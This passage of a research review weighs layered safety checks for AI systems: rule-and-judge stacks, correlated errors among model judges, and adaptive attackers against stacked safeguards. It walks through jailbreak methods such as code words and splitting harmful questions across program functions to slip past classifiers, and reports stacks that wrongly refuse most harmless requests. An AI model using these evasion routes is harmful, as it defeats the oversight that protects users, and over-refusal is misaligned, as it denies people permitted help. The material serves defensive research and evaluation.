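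An extra pack of rules for cloud services lowered the rules' strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it added no catches to any of the three-judge stacks. Nearly all the harmful actions it newly caught were in one set of cases about cloud services and related systems, and all four judges had already caught every one of those actions. The people who wrote the pack hadn't used that set, so the improvement in the rules was genuine. On that set, the pack lowered the layer count of the rules and Haiku from 1.76 to 1.56, because the rules' own miss rate fell while the joint misses stayed the same. This didn't make the stack worse, so layer count alone is a poor basis for choosing checks.

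A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions but still added 9 catches under strict scoring. Yang concludes that a check's value depends on both its method and its knowledge of the field. Four additions are too few to separate the two. Yang also had no weak judge to test, though the prediction is that one would add almost nothing.

For the refund assistant, the most useful test cases for a new check are the bad replies that the current stack has released. The shop has to find these through complaints or by having someone read a random sample of released replies. It also needs to run the new check on harmless replies, because a check that flags everything would have perfect added coverage.

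### Scoring a verdict of "review"

GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. The other judges did so on 2 to 17, and the rules on 3. Yang lists five conclusions that reverse when "review" changes from a catch to a miss:

- GPT-5.5's own miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8%, so it goes from by far the most accurate judge to an ordinary one.
- Its φ with the Claude judges rises from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33, so it no longer looks less coupled than the others.
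- The catches it adds to the three Claude judges fall from 21 to 13, because the other 8 were reviews.
- Its pairs with Claude judges lose about half their lead in layer count over pairs of Claude judges.
- The number of comparisons in which the rules with a judge significantly beat two judges rises from 6 of 12 to all 12.

In all five cases, counting "review" as a catch favours the judge that gives that answer most often, though some of the results change in size more than they reverse. A judge that answered "review" to everything would miss nothing under that scoring.

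How to score a "review" answer depends on what happens next. If an employee reads every escalated refund before the shop pays it, "review" stops the payment, at least until the employee decides. If the shop's software pays unless a check answers "block", "review" is a miss. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't show how many of the 47 actions a person would have stopped.

### False alarms

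Of the 379 harmless actions, Haiku flagged 18, Opus 16 and Sonnet 4. To include a third company, Yang also ran a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of cases, which together contain 246 harmless actions. According to the appendix, the rules and DeepSeek each flagged 17 of these, 6 of them in common. If the two checks made mistakes independently, they would share about one. A veto by either check would block 28 of the 246, and a confirmation rule, which requires both to flag an action, would block 6.

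The six shared false alarms were all commands that resembled attacks, such as network or monitoring commands. On harmful actions, the same two checks' results were almost uncorrelated (φ = 0.06). Two checks can therefore miss different harmful actions and still flag the same harmless ones. The other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so the overlap may be specific to one model. Yang doesn't base further claims on these six cases.

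### How far the result reaches

The rules and all three sets of cases come from AgentTrust, Yang's own project. The project's team tuned the rules on one set and added rules when cases in another exposed gaps. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of these two sets. In the third set, on cloud services and related systems, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. Rules like these will let through about half of whatever a judge misses there. The layer counts for the rules and a judge on that set are 1.75 to 2.05, but the minimum is already 1.54 to 1.73. In 12 direct comparisons on the same set, the rules with a judge beat two judges only once under strict scoring and never under primary scoring.

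Yang found no coupling between the rules and the judges, but could not show that they are independent. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. Yang decided in advance to accept anything between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four rule-judge pairs passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, which missed very few actions under primary scoring, the data fit any ratio from 0.31 to 10. All four pairs passed a looser test based on φ, but Yang discarded that test because a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 also passed it.

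The only cases from another team are 558 risky shell scripts from a benchmark called RedCode. Every check did badly on them: the rules missed 431, and the Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means complete coupling and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, about half the 0.86 to 1.10 they scored on Yang's own data. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so the rules still complemented a judge better than a second judge did. Most of the coupling came from scripts that were hard for every check. A team whose checks are poorly suited to its field can expect results closer to these.

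The difference between rules and judges held when Yang repeated the experiment, collecting the Claude verdicts again with fixed model versions. The judges' own error rates changed a lot, but under strict scoring, the rules with a judge again counted as 1.88 to 2.18 layers and two judges as 1.20 to 1.37.

Yang tested only pattern rules. Code that checks an exact rule, such as the refund limit, misses violations of that rule only when the code or its data is wrong. None of these studies measured how such faults relate to a judge's errors.

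### Judges from different companies

Using judges from different companies helped little in Yang's data, though many teams do it in the hope that the judges will make different mistakes. Under strict scoring, DeepSeek paired with any one of the other four judges counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude judges.

Larger studies also find shared errors across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Models sold under different company names may even be the same model. One from Google and one from a company called Writer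 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

The 60% figure doesn't apply to checks that only pass or flag, because such a check can be wrong about a given reply in only one way. The relevant measure for these checks is how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that shared mistakes affect a single judge. When they used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it made some of the same mistakes. If the shop uses the same model as its assistant and its policy judge, the judge may accept the assistant's misreading of the returns policy because it misreads the policy in the same way.

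Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average φ of 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a standard formula for k judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

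Adding more judges with this φ can't raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

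Kohli's effective votes measure how much information an average of the votes contains, which matters for majority voting, while Yang's layers describe joint misses, which matter under a veto. Haiku and Opus have 1.32 layers and about 1.4 effective votes. The finding that one good judge can beat a panel is also about majority voting, since adding a weaker judge can't add misses under a veto.

The most recent models are more accurate, but their errors are no less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across all six leading models in the study, the errors of models from different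 companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

The correlation between these leading models and five small open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding the small models to a panel of the six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the small models were right only 66% of the time on a task where guessing gets 50%, and random errors are uncorrelated with any other model's errors. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were barely more accurate than the small ones. The mixed panel did best on that set, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the same three models. Mixing strong and weak judges in a majority vote seems to help when the strong ones have little advantage on the task.

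Using models from several companies helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews similar evidence on software written by language models. It reports that Nogueira and colleagues found that combining models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The improvement depended far more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the prompt.

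### Antivirus engines

Security researchers measured the value of combining checks long before anyone used language models as judges. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) studied pairs of antivirus engines in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) used the same data to study larger groups in *Diversity for Security*. The data came from 1,599 malicious files that decoy computers on the internet collected in 2008. The researchers sent each file to 32 engines every day for up to 30 days, and later dropped the six worst engines to avoid overstating the benefit of combining them.

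None of the other 26 engines caught every file on every day. When an alarm from any one engine was enough to block a file, 80 of the 325 possible pairs caught them all, as did 1,353 of the 2,600 possible groups of three. No file got past more than 14 engines on the same day.

The gains from combining engines were smaller four years later. In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (2013), Cukier, Gashi and colleagues tested 922 files from August 2012 on the best 35 of 42 engines. Fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of groups of three caught everything, and some malware got past as many as 31 engines. Groups had to be larger when engines were required to agree. For nine in ten groups to catch everything, each group needed 14 or 15 engines if one alarm was enough, 20 or 21 if two had to agree, and 23 or 24 if three did.

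All these engines worked by comparing files with a list of known malware, but combining them still helped, probably because the companies' lists had different gaps. Bishop and colleagues found that the engines differed in which files they missed and in how many days they took to start catching them. Two checks of the same kind can therefore complement each other if they draw on different information, which is harder to arrange with language models trained on much of the same text.

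Neither antivirus study included harmless files, so an engine that flagged every file would have scored perfectly. The studies also report how many groups caught everything, which isn't comparable with a correlation or a layer count. They are better evidence that combining checks can help than of how much it would help with layered AI checks.

### What a fixed test set cannot show

Even a fairly large test set leaves wide uncertainty about rare events. The rules and Opus missed the same 7 of 560 cases, which is consistent with a true joint miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. False alarms are even harder to measure, because almost all real traffic is harmless. A check that flagged none of Yang's 379 harmless actions could still have a false alarm rate of almost 0.8%, which would block nearly 800 of every 100,000 harmless replies.

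The mix of cases also affects the coupling. The card-number pattern and the policy judge may seem to miss the same replies if a shop's test set contains no disclosures with the digits spelled out, while the judge may seem to cover all the pattern's gaps if the set contains many. Yang's set on cloud services overrepresents clear-cut cases, because the project removed the 31 of its original 224 cases on which a human annotator disagreed with the proposed label. Checks probably differ most from one another, and from the people who write the policy, on ambiguous actions.

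Like a replay of old logs, a set of separate actions can't show what an agent does after a rejection.

Results can also become outdated when the team changes nothing. Yang sent 112 batches of cases to Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had replied. In an earlier collection, a judge recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 harmful actions and flagged 6 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, the same recorded version missed 21 and flagged 76. Cukier and colleagues found that several antivirus engines stopped detecting files they had caught earlier, possibly because the vendors had removed or merged entries in their lists. A team should log the model that actually answers each call and rerun its test set regularly.

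A fixed set of cases also doesn't change in response to the checks. In Yang's data, 7 of 560 actions get past both the rules and Opus. An attacker who finds one such action can send it repeatedly, and every attempt will be a joint miss. Yang warns that a layer count near 2 offers no protection against an attacker who looks for exactly those cases.

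## Experiments with adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker learns how a stack of checks works and keeps changing the input until something gets through. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a 71% success rate for an attack that targeted a pipeline's layers in stages. Conventional attacks had a 0% success rate on the same requests, according to *STACK* (2026).

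The most detailed measurements come from Alotaibi and Ahmed, who attacked seven safeguards one at a time, in pairs and as a complete stack. Their study has two versions, which are easy to mistake for separate studies. The first, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, appeared in August 2026 with two more authors and reported that stacked defences fail together. It was the only earlier measurement of this kind that Yang found before testing rules and judges without an attacker. The revised version repeats the experiment with better controls and withdraws some of the first version's conclusions. The figures below come from the revision unless otherwise noted.

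### Seven safeguards and an attacker who knows them

The attacker tried to make a language model answer 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The main target was Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because they could not study how safeguards fail together if the safeguards hardly ever failed. They then repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another older open model, which refuses much more readily.

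The safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks a message if the model assigns part of it a very low probability;
- an anomaly check, which looks for unusual text using code alone;
- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies both the message and the reply;
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the target model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer;
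- a priming prompt, which adds instructions that make the model readier to refuse;
- an aggregator, which sends the model four slightly garbled copies of the message and returns a refusal or an answer, whichever most copies produced.

The guard model is the closest match to the refund assistant's policy judge, and the anomaly check is a proxy rule. None of the seven is an exact rule like the refund limit, which blocks an 80-dollar refund however the attacker words the message. The priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model writes rather than giving a verdict.

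The attacker knew each safeguard as deployed and could adapt its input to each request. When attacking a safeguard, it also started from the inputs that had worked best on the unprotected model. It therefore searched more against each safeguard than against the unprotected model, which makes the safeguards look slightly worse than they are. Three independent runs gave a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. An attempt succeeded if an automated grader judged the model's reply harmful.

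Without safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. Used alone, the guard model reduced this to 3% and the aggregator reduced it to 65%. With any one of the other five safeguards, the success rate stayed between 72% and 75%, no different from having none.

Several of these five had looked useful against attackers who didn't adapt. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the inputs that the attacker had adapted to it. The likelihood filter blocked every input from one fixed attack, but none from the adaptive attacker.

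### Three questions with different answers

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether an attacker can beat two safeguards on the same requests, using a different input for each. The second is whether both safeguards fail on the same input. The third is how much gets through when the attacker targets the full stack of safeguards.

Suppose an attacker wants the refund assistant to disclose ten card numbers. For each number, one reply gets past the card-number pattern and a different reply gets past the policy judge, but each check catches the reply that gets past the other. Each check therefore fails on all ten numbers when tested alone. When both checks are used together, the attacker could get anywhere from none to all ten numbers, depending on whether other replies exist that get past both and whether the attacker can find them.

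Testing judges separately can also make a pair look safer than it is. If a judge always gives the same answer to the same input, two copies of it fail on exactly the same inputs. But if the search involves some luck, an attacker might beat one copy on the first five numbered cases and the other on the last five. Someone comparing the separate tests would then see no shared failures and predict that nothing gets past the pair, even though all ten successful replies get past both copies.

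The coupling formula applies only to failures on the same input, so it can't use a φ from separate attacks to predict what a deployed stack lets through. The first version of the study blurred this difference by describing safeguards as failing on overlapping inputs, although each had faced inputs adapted to it alone.

### Beaten on the same requests

When the attacker targeted each safeguard separately, the same requests tended to succeed against all of them. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, φ is between 0.49 and 0.65. The first version also found a positive φ for all 15 pairs it could measure, and the claim that stacked defences fail together comes from that result.

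The revision adds a baseline for these numbers. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against the model with no safeguards and computed φ between the runs, which averaged 0.62. The three φ values between runs differ by up to 0.09, and no pair of safeguards exceeds their average by more than 0.03. Two different safeguards therefore agree about as closely as two runs with no safeguard.

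Much of this agreement arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard the team puts around the model. This is the same variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, with an attacker in place of random inputs. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed account for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ for the 15 pairs falls from 0.59 to 0.17.

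The safeguards are still far from independent, but a team can't use the experiment to identify which two share a weakness. The first version recommended using φ to choose which safeguards to combine. The revision concludes that φ isn't precise enough for that with 100 requests and this attacker.

Pairs that include the guard model have a φ of only 0.01 to 0.11. These low values mostly reflect how few attempts got past the guard. About three failures per run leave little to correlate, so the low φ is weak evidence that the guard complements the other checks.

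### Failing on the same input

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the safeguards on identical inputs. They took the 800 final inputs from one run (100 from each of the seven attacks on a safeguard and 100 from the attack on the unprotected model) and sent each one to every safeguard and to the unprotected model.

Neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any of the 800 inputs. The model's own reply came through unchanged with both, so they had to fail on the same inputs, and their φ of exactly 1 doesn't show that they share every weakness. The anomaly check and the middle-layer probe also blocked few inputs, 7 and 30 respectively, while the guard model blocked 786.

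An experiment can detect this by including the unprotected model in the comparison. If the results are the same with and without a check, the check has no effect on those inputs, and its correlation with other checks is meaningless. A shop can do the same by looking at which bad replies would have gone out with each check switched off.

The number of inputs a check blocks doesn't measure how many successful attacks it prevents. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 inputs but prevented few successful attacks, because the model would have refused nearly all of those inputs anyway. The anomaly check blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded.

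### Attacking the assembled stack

For six stacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the result of a direct attack with a prediction from the separate tests. The prediction is the share of requests on which the attacker had beaten every member of the stack in those tests.

| Stack | Success against the assembled stack | Predicted from separate tests | Success against its best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
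| Likelihood filter + anomaly check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe + priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly check + aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. With 300 attempts each, the figures are uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Most of the checks in these pairs also do nothing against this attacker, so adding them to another check can't help. None of the pairs includes the guard model, so the result doesn't contradict Yang's finding that pattern rules add a lot to a model judge on fixed cases. It does show that an attacker can make some safeguards useless.

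Without the guard, the six remaining safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the aggregator alone. The team would have expected 47% from the separate tests, so the actual improvement was less than half the expected one. Multiplying the six individual attack success rates, as if the safeguards were independent, gives an estimate of 14%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the safeguards. Their own figures suggest that luck explains much of it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a φ of 0.62 between them. The share of requests on which both succeed is therefore

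0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%.

If two safeguards did nothing, the separate tests would predict a 67% attack success rate for the pair, but a direct attack would still succeed 74% of the time. The likelihood filter and the anomaly check show the same 7-point gap, though neither alters anything. With six separate runs, an attacker is more likely to miss a request through bad luck in at least one, so the prediction falls further. A team that predicts its stack's performance this way will be too optimistic even if its checks don't interact.

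The full stack of seven checks let through 7 of 300 attempts (2%), compared with 9 (3%) for the guard alone. The difference could easily be due to chance. The guard alone let through so few attempts that the experiment can't show whether the other six checks add anything.

The two versions of the study also report very different results for the stack without the guard. In the first version, a direct attack on the six remaining safeguards succeeded on none of the 100 requests, although the separate tests had predicted 19. The first version concluded that predictions from separate tests overestimate the risk. In the revision, the attacker beat the same six kinds of safeguard on 57% of attempts, which was more than predicted. The revision used different thresholds and three runs instead of one, among other changes, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference. But it does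 show that a single search that finds no successful attacks is weak evidence that the safeguards are secure.

### A second kind of attacker

All these results come from one automated attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried another, which could read the model's replies and adapt to them. It typically had 24 candidate inputs per request, compared with 720 for the first attacker. The table gives the share of requests on which each attacker succeeded.

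| Safeguard | Main attacker | Reply-reading attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Anomaly check | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

With so few attempts, the reply-reading attacker did worse than the main attacker against everything except the guard model, where its success rate was six times as high. The guard was much better at detecting the main attacker's inputs, and a smaller budget can't explain the higher success rate.

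Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still stopped 81% of the reply-reading attacker's attempts. But 78% failed against the unprotected model too, so the guard's measured contribution here was small. The priming prompt cut the same attacker's success rate from 22% to 7%, though it had no effect on the main attacker. A team that had tested only the main attacker would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt, which worked best against the reply-reading attacker.

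An attacker who tried both approaches would have got past the guard on 64 of 300 attempts (21%), because the two attackers mostly succeeded on different requests. A stack's measured strength therefore applies only to the attackers it was tested against. The obvious response is to combine the guard with the priming prompt, but that pair wasn't among the four tested, and the priming prompt has a large drawback.

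### The cost in false refusals

A safeguard can also stop the model from answering harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted every harmless request that got no answer, whether a check blocked it or the model refused. They used 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones and 400 from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal.

| Arrangement | Refused, matched set | Refused, OR-Bench |
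|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Priming prompt alone | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, predicted from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

The predicted refusal rate counts each request that at least one safeguard refuses when tested alone, which gives 60% on the matched set. If the refusals were independent, the prediction would be 81%, so the overlap among them should have lowered the refusal rate by about 20 points. But the assembled stack refused 83% of the requests. It refused all 60 that were predicted and 23 others that no safeguard refuses alone. On OR-Bench, it answered 2 of the 400 requests.

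Luck in the search can't explain this gap, since nobody adapted the harmless requests, and all three runs gave the same figure on the matched set. The gap is therefore much better evidence for interaction than the results on harmful requests.

A shop shouldn't expect to lose 83% of its ordinary traffic, because both sets contain requests that resemble harmful ones, unlike questions about late parcels. The thresholds were also set using general instructions, with each adjustable check meant to block only 1% of them. At that setting, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the matched harmless requests, so a threshold that works on one kind of traffic may be far too strict on another.

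The priming prompt also accounts for much of the over-refusal. By itself, it led to refusals on 86% of the OR-Bench requests. A team that tested it separately would notice this and probably remove it. Even so, against the main attacker, going from a single strong check, the guard model, to all seven safeguards raised refusals on the matched set from 26% to 83% with no measurable gain in security.

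The first version of the study also estimates the effect of requiring more than one safeguard to trigger before blocking. Predictions from separate tests gave 1% attack success and 52% refusals if any one of seven safeguards could block, and 19% and 30% if two had to trigger. These predictions have the same weakness as the others, so they are a better guide to the direction of the trade-off than to its size.

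### When one safeguard changes what the next one sees

If checks only read a request and return fixed verdicts, a veto stack refuses exactly the requests that at least one check refuses. The 23 extra refusals are possible because two of the safeguards change how the model replies. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions, which makes it more likely to refuse, and the aggregator then sends that model garbled copies of the message.

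A small shift in how often the model refuses can have a large effect once the aggregator takes a majority. In an invented example, suppose the model normally refuses 20% of the garbled copies of some harmless request, and 40% with the priming prompt. Suppose also that the aggregator uses five copies, which avoids ties, and that the model refuses each copy independently. The model then refuses a majority of the copies 6% of the time without the priming prompt and 32% of the time with it. With the priming prompt alone, the model might still have answered the original, ungarbled request. Two safeguards can therefore jointly refuse a request that each would allow on its own.

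The same can happen in the refund assistant without an attacker. Suppose the card-number check masks digits instead of blocking the reply, and it mistakes a parcel tracking number for a card number. If the policy judge runs next, it may block the reply for not answering the customer's question, although it would have passed the original. If the judge runs first, it passes the reply, the check then masks the tracking number, and the customer receives a row of asterisks. The shop then learns of the mistake from a complaint instead of a blocked reply.

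Altering a message can also weaken a later check. A step that shortens long messages might cut the sentence that would have led the judge to flag the message. The tests of the judge alone wouldn't reveal this, because they used complete messages.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their stack in one fixed order: the likelihood filter, the anomaly check and the probes, then the guard model, the priming prompt and the aggregator. They warn that the same seven safeguards in another order would be a different system. They didn't compare orders, so their experiment shows that the safeguards interact but not how much a better order would help. A team whose checks alter text should test the order it intends to use, and test again if it moves a check. Where possible, it can give later checks both the original and the altered text, so that they still have the evidence an earlier step removed.

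### Testing a stack under attack

Most of the comparisons are uninformative on Llama-2 because the model refuses too much. The main attacker succeeded on only about 15% of requests without safeguards, and on none of 300 attempts against all seven safeguards. The unprotected model refused half of the matched harmless requests, and with the full stack it refused every harmless request in both sets. Once everything is refused, no test can show whether a prediction of refusals is too low.

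The stack without the guard still gave a usable result. It let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the predicted 1.3%, and again did no better than its best member, the priming prompt, which let through 5.3%. Before a full test, Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest two small runs on the unprotected model, one with the attacker and one with harmless requests. If hardly any attacks succeed, or hardly any harmless requests get an answer, the full test will reveal little about how the checks combine.

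The aggregator results show why systems that are attacked separately should also be compared on the same inputs. On Llama-2, the attacker succeeded 50% of the time against the aggregator and 15% against the unprotected model, but most of this difference came from the inputs. The inputs adapted to the aggregator succeeded 53% of the time against it and 42% against the unprotected model. The remaining difference could be chance, but the aggregator didn't help on those inputs. On Vicuna, the same comparison shows that the aggregator did help.

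The labels are another source of error. The automated grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second grader judged 167 of those to be harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards against the main attacker. This resembles the problem of scoring "review" in Yang's data, and a team that uses a model to grade its tests should look at the replies the model refused to grade.

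One of the researchers also labelled 618 replies by hand, mainly ones that were difficult for the grader, without seeing its verdicts. The researcher marked 494 as harmful, while the automated grader marked 402. Replacing the grader's verdicts with these labels raises the measured attack success rate by up to 6 percentage points per safeguard. Even then, no two safeguards agree more than two runs against the unprotected model do. Errors of this size are too small to explain the guard model's drop from 74% to 3%, but they are as large as many of the differences among the other six safeguards, so the ranking of those six is uncertain.

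## Reports from systems in use: cascades of cheap and expensive checks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe cascades, in which a check that takes little compute clears most of the traffic and one that needs more is applied to the rest. Their reports contain figures that an outside experiment can't produce, such as how much real traffic reaches the second check and how often real users are refused. The people who built the systems also wrote the reports, so the figures warrant some caution.

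### Setting the thresholds

In most cascades the first check gives each output a score, and the team chooses a cut-off. The system releases outputs that score below the cut-off and sends the rest to the second check. Suppose the shop's small classifier scores 100,000 replies, of which 100 disclose a card number. With a cut-off of 0.1, it clears 90% of the harmless replies and 2 of the disclosures, leaving about 10,100 replies for the policy judge to read. Raising the cut-off to 0.3 reduces that to about 3,100, because the classifier then clears 97% of the harmless replies, but it also clears 10 of the disclosures.

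The lower cut-off flags a tenth of all harmless replies. That would ruin the product if a flag blocked the reply, but here it only triggers a judge call and a short delay. The first check can therefore flag far more replies than a check that blocks them itself. But the judge never sees the disclosures that the first check misses, so at a cut-off of 0.3 the stack misses at least 10% of disclosures even if the judge is perfect. Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.3 saves about 7,000 judge calls and lets through 8 more disclosures, so it is worthwhile only if a disclosure costs the shop less than roughly 900 judge calls do.

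A team can also add an upper cut-off. The first check blocks any reply that scores above it, and only the middle band goes to the judge. This avoids few judge calls when harm is rare. If half the disclosures and 0.1% of the harmless replies score above 0.95, blocking them avoids 150 of about 10,100 judge calls. Two-thirds of those 150 replies are harmless, and they stay blocked because the judge never reviews them.

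Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a method for choosing both cut-offs on labelled data. The method starts by sending every case to the expensive check, then moves cases step by step to the cheap one, which clears the lowest scores and blocks the highest. Each step moves cases from whichever end of the scale adds the least error per expensive call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the cheap check is sometimes right where the expensive one is wrong. A team whose budget falls between two settings can apply one to a random share of the traffic and the other to the rest.

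### What a developer's own figures can show

Only the developer can measure refusals on its own traffic. A low refusal rate means that false alarms are also rare. If a system refuses 0.05% of exchanges, false alarms make up at most 0.05% of all exchanges, whatever the mix of users.

Misses are hard to count in use because nobody labels the traffic that a system clears. Published miss rates come from paid attackers or test sets, and the developer usually chooses both. Outsiders can check whether the numbers are consistent but can seldom rerun the tests.

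The reports also describe systems at different stages of development. Anthropic measured its classifiers on Claude's production traffic, and its automatic permission mode is a product in daily use. Google runs probes in Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets. The cybersecurity model CTO is a research prototype.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Paid attackers tried to find one strategy that worked on eight target questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

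| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first system failed because one classifier read only the prompt and the other read only the reply. Attackers got harmful questions past the input classifier by scattering them through the functions of a computer program. They also told the model to use code words, such as calling chemical reagents food flavourings, which the output classifier couldn't interpret without the prompt. The second system replaced both classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together as the model writes. It was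 harder to get past but cost 50% more to run.

The cascade reduced the cost. Its first stage is a model about a third of the size and cost of the second, which is a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set the first stage's cut-off low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection. They set the second stage's cut-off so that this stage alone would flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats.

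Only about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total cost. That figure is consistent with the cost per call. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the first costs 0.33 on all traffic and the second adds an average of 0.10, so the first stage's share is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10) = 77%. Halving the escalation rate would save only about 12% of the total, while halving the cost of the first stage would save about 38%. A team with a cascade like this has more to gain from making the first stage cheaper, even though the second costs three times as much per call.

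The cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the earlier single classifier, but most of that saving comes from the newer second-stage classifier, which by itself uses three times less compute than the old one. The first stage accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The security figures are less certain than the cost figures, because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the fourth system were no better than the first, attackers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, giving attackers sample questions with the marking scheme, and raising the top reward to 35,000 dollars. The systems protected different Claude models too.

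No attacker in the reward programme found a strategy that beat the two-stage cascade on all eight questions at the required level of detail. Expert attackers outside the programme did find such strategies, with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers in the programme also found no such strategy against the fourth system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but the outside experts' success against the cascade makes this weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software created effective jailbreaks during development, which testing the classifiers alone would not reveal.

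### Signals from inside the model

The fourth system replaces the first-stage model with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it processes and generates text. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of the harmful ones, fewer than the old first-stage model and nearly as few as the Haiku-based classifier. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

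Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's and the classifier's rankings of the exchanges also differed more than the two classifiers' rankings did. This resembles Yang's finding about pattern rules and model judges, but here both checks are trained models that learned from similar examples. They differ in their input, which is text for the classifier and the protected model's internal state for the probe. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to score it, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

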